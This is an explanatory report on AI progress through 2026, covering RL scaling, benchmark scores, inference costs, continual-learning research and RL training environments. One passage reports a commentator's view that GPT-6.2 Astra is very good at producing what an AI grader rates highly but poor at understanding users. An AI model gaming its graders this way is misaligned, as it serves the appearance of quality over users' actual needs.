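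This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about cheap RL rather than progress from all sources. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), Ord clarified that he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing only from 2027. He thought added compute's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve. The index shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extended to 12 November, the line gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, though it is only one model, and the new scoring method changed scores by about a point on average.

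The ECI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a new record-holder's lead over the previous one is often within the margin of error. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks.

Scores on individual tests have risen even faster. The best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 when the test came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% for that model. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. With almost every problem solved, the test can measure little further progress.

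ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% for Astra, but that result came from a different harness with memory features OpenAI designed. Only the 62.7% score can be fairly compared with the scores of other developers' models.

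METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so time horizons can't be used to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

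### Progress per year and per unit of compute

Model capabilities can rise steadily from year to year despite steeply diminishing returns to compute. For example, a developer's compute might grow 2.5-fold each year while its models gain 14 ECI points a year.

| Year | Compute (first year = 1) | Points gained | Points per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 14 | 5.6 |
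| 3 | 6.25 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 14 | 0.9 |

Progress is linear when plotted against time, but each unit of compute yields only 6% as much progress in the fourth year as in the first. Progress slows as soon as the developer can't keep multiplying its compute. The ECI record therefore shows that developers have sustained the pace of progress, but it isn't evidence that returns to compute are constant.

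Whether returns are diminishing also depends on the unit of progress. Nobody can say whether a rise from 160 to 174 is as valuable as one from 126 to 140. METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, hours of human work, and they grow exponentially. METR estimated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others are closer to four months. Even doubling every four months is eightfold growth in a year, compared with 2.5-fold growth in compute. By that measure, returns to compute appear to be increasing.

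Neither calculation isolates the effect of compute, because developers also improved their algorithms and training data in those years. If better algorithms account for much of the gain, the return on compute alone is lower than either calculation shows.

### Small gains in reliability and much longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how small gains on short tasks can produce large gains on long ones. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing N steps is p^N. The model therefore has even odds of finishing a task of length

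N = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, a single-step benchmark shows a gain of only half a percentage point, but the model can now finish tasks twice as long. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish, so a test of short tasks can look nearly saturated while the model is becoming much more useful.

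Whether returns to compute still diminish depends on how much compute it takes to halve the error rate, which the formula doesn't specify. If halving it takes twice the compute, task length grows in proportion to compute. If it takes ten times the compute, each doubling of task length takes ten times as much compute as the last, and returns diminish on long tasks too.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. A coding agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the bug, so it can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason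 before each answer reduced it.

Ord had proposed a similar model of AI agents, in which the chance of failure is the same for every minute a person would need for the task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 70-minute task would have a 99% chance of completing a one-minute task. In the discussion thread "Tremlett and Ord", he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on. Estimates of the longest task agents can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20 between Hamilton's model and METR's. The published horizons are therefore a poor guide to work in which failure has serious consequences.

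### Whether high inference costs last

If RL mainly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, its gains raise the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably based on. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer.

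Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as each model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10, and the agent still failed half the time.

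Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending more on longer tasks should not by itself count as inference scaling. A longer task naturally takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. If one agent does an hour's work for $10 and its successor does four hours' work for $40, the total cost has quadrupled, but the cost per hour of work is the same. AI labour becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to human cost. GPT-5's costs did also rise relative to human cost as it neared its limit. But a new model that does longer tasks at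 the same low fraction of human cost has improved through something other than inference scaling.

Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often require long and expensive answers, but argues that their cost soon falls. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Across such comparisons, the cost of a given level of performance falls roughly five to ten times a year, as developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and buy better chips. At the fastest of these rates, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that small models trained on the output of larger ones are more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than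 in practice, so the real decline may be slower.

More recent prices support this reply. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the Intelligence Index score of GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes part of the saving to shorter outputs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch AI study that found the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. However, these are prices, which a developer can lower without lowering its own costs.

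The two sides mostly describe different customers. Those who need the same work done every year will soon pay very little, while those who always want the newest abilities will keep paying the high initial price. Ord himself expects costs to come down some time after a model first reaches a given horizon. If they fall by a factor of five to ten each year, an agent that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. Ord predicts that this delay will grow, but this is uncertain. It will grow if the initial cost of new abilities rises faster than prices fall.

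### Uneven progress across kinds of work

Averages such as the ECI can conceal large differences between fields. On Lee's separate indices, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so automatic checking doesn't guarantee equal progress.

Computer use is another example. A program can often verify whether an agent has filled in a form or changed a setting correctly, yet scores have been well below those in mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Scores may lag partly because developers find it hard to build practice environments that they can reset and replay. The gap may be closing, since TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*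 (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, though this is a newer version of the test and the scores aren't directly comparable. But on AutomationBench, the same model scored only 51.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

The contrast is sharper with work that no program can check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In the same issue, he calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants, and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

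One would expect this from heavy training against imperfect scores, but Mowshowitz is a commentator judging largely from users' reactions. Yin and colleagues also showed that RL with a reward model can greatly improve conversation, at least as other models judge it. Few tests could confirm or refute Mowshowitz's impression, because work that is hard to check is also hard to turn into a benchmark. In a discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord argues that benchmarks have become less representative for this reason. Developers apply RL to abilities that they can score and care about, so scores now rise faster than performance on everything else. If he is right, the gain of 14 points a year overstates how fast models are improving in general.

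Research involves both well-defined and open-ended problems. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks as flat, despite steep gains on benchmarks. This may be because practice on well-defined problems does little for open-ended ones, or because models improve at most parts of a research task but still fail at one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, argues similarly in an interview with Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weaker areas and poorer judgement then hold back the whole project, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

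In the same interview, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which AI becomes excellent at everything developers put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap persists between those and the real world. He considers this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

### Separating RL from everything else

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this progress comes from RL. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, RL and alignment together, and developers rarely disclose how much compute each stage took. To isolate the effect of RL, a researcher would have to vary its compute while keeping the base model, training tasks, algorithm and answer length the same, which only the developer can do with a frontier model.

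The closest public comparison for isolating RL's effect is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point difference is more than models without reasoning gain in a year, and R1's additional training added little to the total training cost. But R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and writes much longer answers, so the difference isn't due to RL alone.

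The timing of the acceleration is ambiguous too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year around April 2024, and linked this loosely to reasoning models and RL. But the first reasoning model, o1, appeared that September, so part of the acceleration may have another cause. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October 2024, which fits the RL explanation better.

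Even with complete records, it might not be possible to assign RL a definite share of a model's improvement, because RL's effect depends on the base model. Suppose RL raises one model's score from 40 to 50 and a better pre-trained model's score from 45 to 65. RL accounts for 10 points of the total gain from 40 to 65 if it is counted first, and 20 points if the better pre-training is counted first. Shen and colleagues found this kind of interaction in chess experiments, where better pre-training made RL more productive.

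The software around a model also affects its score, which complicates the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses on the same day, with no change in training.

According to *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published data on how its models' pre-training perplexity, a measure of their uncertainty about the next token, has improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Outsiders could use this to see how much pre-training has contributed. To redraw Ord's chart for current models, they would also need each model's RL compute and its scores at a fixed answer length.

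## Training on one task after another

A model that kept learning from its work would have to train on one task after another, perhaps for years. Such training can fail through catastrophic forgetting, in which the network forgets what it learned earlier, or through loss of plasticity, in which it loses its capacity to learn anything new. A network could have either problem without the other.

### Networks that stop learning

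*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured plasticity with thousands of equally difficult tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two classes of image, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network then moved on to another pair, keeping all its learned weights except those in the output layer. Since the tasks never got harder, falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

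The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. This happened at every reported learning rate.

RL had the same problem. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. After the first change, the robot walked worse and worse. Very long training on a single task can also destroy the ability to learn. With constant friction, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. By then, most of the network's artificial neurons were dormant, meaning almost inactive.

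Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to each ordinary update. The algorithm keeps a running average of each hidden unit's contribution, which is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights (the parameters on its connections to the next layer). A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. From time to time, the algorithm resets the unit that contributes least, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output. The new unit is protected from replacement for its first 100 or 1,000 updates. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

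With this change, the networks kept learning well throughout the ImageNet tasks. In another experiment, the researchers added image classes five at a time until there were 100. An ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, while continual backpropagation removed the deficit. Simply pulling all weights towards zero at each update also preserved plasticity in many cases.

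Language models are much larger and have a different architecture. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight small language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary table), on eight languages in rotation. Each turn used 5 billion tokens of one language. After each full round, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

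At first, practice on other languages made most of the models quicker to learn Vietnamese. Later, every model became slower. The decline began immediately after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a power law to its onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token turns before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger can train for only about 6.7 times as many turns before it declines. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. The researchers cite an earlier study by Springer and colleagues that fits these figures. It found that models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training,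 while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

The forecast for 7 billion parameters still extrapolates the fit to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. The effect was far milder than the collapse of the walking robot, and small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it. But it also appeared in three models trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages, which suggests that ordinary long pre-training can cause it.

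It is unclear whether replacing units, as continual backpropagation does, would help. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity even though its share of dormant units did not keep rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not try replacing units, and they did not measure plasticity during RL.

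### Why RL forgets less than imitation

Forgetting is easier to measure, because it can appear after training on a single new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for departing from the base model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

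As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing much of their earlier ability, and in mathematics even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in that ability. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same difference between RL and SFT.

Like Huan and colleagues, the researchers point to how far training shifts the model's answers, and they measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

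KL = sum over all answers y of π₀(y | x) × ln[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

averaged over the new task's questions x. Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. The divergence is large when training makes the base model's usual answers rare.

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method one in 40% of its attempts and by method two in 10%, and fails in the rest. RL and SFT each raise its accuracy to 90%, but the examples used for SFT happen to follow method two.

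| | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method one | 40% | 72% | 5% |
| Correct, method two | 10% | 18% | 85% |
| Wrong | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from base model | 0 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

In this idealised case, RL makes both correct methods more frequent, in proportion to how often the model already used them, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. SFT pulls the model towards whichever method its examples use, even if the model seldom used it before. The two trained models are equally accurate, but the SFT model has changed much more.

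To test the explanation, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of change in the parameters. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

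They then worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from the answers a model learns to give, and RL is one way to find such answers.

RL seems to cause less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers (on-policy data). A comparison on the chemistry task included two algorithms that trained on the model's own answers and two that trained on outside answers. In each pair, one algorithm also used mistakes. Both on-policy algorithms caused less forgetting than the other two, whether or not they used mistakes.

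Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness by the divergence with π and π₀ swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment. It also assumes that if the network can represent two models, it can represent any mixture of them, which may not be true of a real network.

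### On-policy data without RL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or solving Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

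The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the practised task and the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
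| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown number puzzles also reduced Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. The drop to zero probably came more from a habit of answering in the wrong form than from lost knowledge. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining revived abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten.

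They also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers. When they collected all the answers before training, the model still forgot a great deal. When they collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, it learned about as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Developers can therefore get most of the protection against forgetting without using RL or generating new answers for every update. Removing GRPO's penalty for departing from the base model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

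Each model in this study learned only one new task before the test, so the results do not show how losses build up over a long series of tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* nevertheless presents it as a study of sequential training on multiple tasks.

### Where RL still forgets

RL sometimes reduced performance on other tasks even when a model was trained on only one new task. GRPO training on IFEval lowered the larger Llama model's performance on other tasks by 3.4 points, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm, lowered it by 7.7. Longer sequences of tasks have produced larger losses on particular skills, as in the two-stage training by Xi and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues.

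Chen, Razin and colleagues also found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* reports. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 but a drop of only 0.9 points, while SFT on the same model's own answers to MMLU produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. KL divergence may be useful for comparing two runs on the same task, but a single threshold for safe training would fail on these results.

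A simplified simulation suggests when RL stops protecting a model from forgetting. It represents the model's answers as a probability curve with one peak for old knowledge and another near the new task. When the new peak had to move only a short way, an RL-like update left the old peak almost intact, while an SFT-like update took some probability from it. When the target was further away, the RL-like update damaged the old peak too. If the curve started with only one peak, the RL-like update did more damage than the SFT-like one. RL may therefore cause the most forgetting when a task requires behaviour very unlike what the model already does.

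The tests in both papers mostly score single attempts, so average accuracy could also hide the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues found. Neither group tested language models with more than 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal note that the pattern at frontier scale is unknown.

### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a reward, but much of what a model should learn at work comes as documents or worked examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model in two roles. The student receives only a question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the same question and an expert's answer. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next token. The update moves the student's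 probabilities towards the teacher's.

The researchers show that this is closely related to RL with a reward for every token:

reward = ln(probability with the example / probability without it)

If the example raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. The reverse change gives a reward of −1.39. The method assigns credit more finely than GRPO does and needs only one answer per question.

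The method depends on how well the model uses an example in its prompt. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them when the prompt included the matching example. The researchers checked 50 of these answers by hand and found valid reasoning in every one, so the model was not merely copying.

To test whether a model could learn new facts, they used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Some test questions asked directly about an event. Others asked about it indirectly, for example by asking which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

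| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The researchers then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next. With SFT, performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved to another. Self-distillation also improved pass@128 on new skills, so it did more than raise the frequency of answers the model could already produce. But three tasks is a short sequence, and in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, loss of plasticity appeared only after many more tasks.

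Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and seven points with 14 billion, because larger models learn more from an example. The student also picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

More fundamentally, the method struggled to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out long reasoning. Staying close to the current model protects old abilities but also makes large changes in behaviour difficult.

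### Updating only a few parameters

Another way to prevent overwriting is to store new knowledge in parameters that the model seldom uses for old knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a few slots that match its current internal state and combines their contents. Ordinary fine-tuning of this table still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar.

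The researchers therefore score every slot in each batch of new text and train only those with the highest scores:

score = (reads of this slot / reads of all slots) × ln[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pre-training text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that accounts for 2% of the reads in the new text but is used in every ordinary batch scores 0.02 × ln 1, which is zero. A slot that accounts for only 0.5% of the reads but is used in just nine ordinary batches scores 0.005 × ln(1,001/10), or 0.023. The algorithm updates the second slot but not the first.

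The team taught the model 1,000 facts, one at a time, using sparse updates that each trained 500 slots. The model's score on Natural Questions, a separate test of factual knowledge, fell by 11%. It fell by 89% after fine-tuning of all parameters, and by 71% after low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. With sparse updates, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other methods. Part of the advantage came from a different optimiser, but the model still forgot less with sparse updates when all methods used the same one.

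Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried the method on an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Replacing three of its layers with memory tables damaged the model, so they trained it on general instructions to repair it. With sparse updates, the model again learned new facts quickly and forgot less than with full fine-tuning. But it learned little from full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, so the methods were not compared at equal amounts of learning. The best rule for choosing which memory slots to update also differed between the two sets of facts. The result supports the original finding in a very small model, and neither team tested whether sparse updates can teach a complex skill.

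### Models that choose or build in their own updates

All these methods leave the choice of training data to people. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which the model prepares its own training. Given a new document, the model writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information in several ways and specify settings such as the learning rate. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and tests the updated version. The test score is the reward in an outer RL loop, which trains the model to write more useful self-edits.

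SEAL is an unusually direct use of RL for learning to learn, but every reward requires a separate fine-tuning run and a test. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In practice, both projects let the model choose only training data and settings. SEAL also focuses more on what to learn than on how to keep old knowledge. Two of its developers, Pari and Agrawal, later cited it in *RL's Razor* among work in which forgetting remains an obstacle to continual improvement.

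Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the network. Their Titans architecture, described in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, attaches a small memory network to the main model. The memory network changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea by updating different parts of a model at different rates, so that some adapt quickly and others preserve older knowledge. It tests one such model, Hope, on language modelling and continual learning. In other tests, the models have to find details in long texts and answer questions about medical records or research papers. Those tests measure memory within one long input, which is easier than learning from months of work.

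### Long context or new weights

Current products mostly avoid the problem by keeping new information outside the network. According to Transformer, companies freeze a frontier model's weights on release, and Claude's memory of earlier conversations is a separate database that it can access. Google lets business customers deliberately fine-tune Gemini with LoRA, but the model doesn't learn from each conversation. Freezing the weights is also safer, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to behave badly.

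Some researchers think external memory will be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a special method. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform society even without continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disagrees, describes the optimists' case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They argue that a new employee may need six months to become productive, but a model with a long enough context window (the text it can use at once) could keep all six months of experience there. RL would already have taught it how to learn from that text.

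Current context windows are far too short to hold a full record of this kind. Ord guesses that an hour and a half of human work corresponds to a million tokens. At that rate, six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would produce some 670 million tokens, more than 300 times the capacity of a 2-million-token window. An agent would have to rely on notes or searches, and could use only what it had written down and managed to find.

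This can work very well for facts. In the experiment with articles about disasters, a model with the right article in its prompt did slightly better than any model that had learned the facts through training. But the researchers always supplied the right article, and a real search often would not. They did not run an equivalent test for skills, such as judging which of a company's unwritten rules matter.

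Patel argues that experience must eventually change the model's weights. Storing a growing record for every user is expensive, and he thinks compressing experience into weights helps people and models generalise from it. He also points out that developers spend 30% to 50% of their computing power on answering users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model, although it reveals what users need and where the model fails. This is a strong argument that information is being wasted, but it does not show that the weights must change during use, because a developer could instead collect the experience and train the next version on it.

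Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL and one of the researchers behind continual backpropagation, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that all learning is continual. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The main experiments by Dohare and colleagues do not establish that, because they tested whether networks could still learn new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones. In the experiment with 100 image classes, the researchers kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result.

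Two people at Anthropic have predicted faster progress. In August 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Research published up to October 2026 does not support Douglas's prediction. In June, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still described continual learning as a fundamental frontier for language models, and in October researchers were still developing a theory of how self-distillation and SFT affect it (*Learning without Overwriting*, 2026). The most successful experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and taught them a few skills or about a thousand facts. Anthropic may have better unpublished methods, and Douglas did not define "satisfying". Amodei's claim was more modest and had no deadline,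 and the results with self-distillation and sparse updates give it some support.

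## Trials of broader rewards, tasks and training environments

Current models learn little after release, so developers try to teach them in advance the skills they will need at work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the industry's main bet as RL on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments. An environment is the setting in which a model acts during training, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site. Developers hope that training in enough environments will produce general problem-solving skill, so that a model can work for weeks on an open-ended project unlike anything it practised.

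### The case for many environments

In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei compares this plan with the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a small, mostly literary collection of text and generalized poorly to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with plausible numbers. Amodei expects RL to generalize in a similar way as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every skill.

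Amodei adds that scores rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, and that "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". Outsiders can't check either claim, because both rest on Anthropic's internal results. His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI is more cautious, saying in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation happens but "there are fundamental limitations". Scale AI helps developers train their models and has a commercial interest in this view, since developers need more environments if training in one improves performance less in others.

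Training on many environments and tasks is expensive, but the largest companies can afford it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for Epoch AI, report that a simple replica of a website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Writing one task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on compute to train on it. At those rates, a million tasks would cost $200 million to $2 billion to write, plus $2.4 billion in compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in one year.

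### Tasks that nobody can replay

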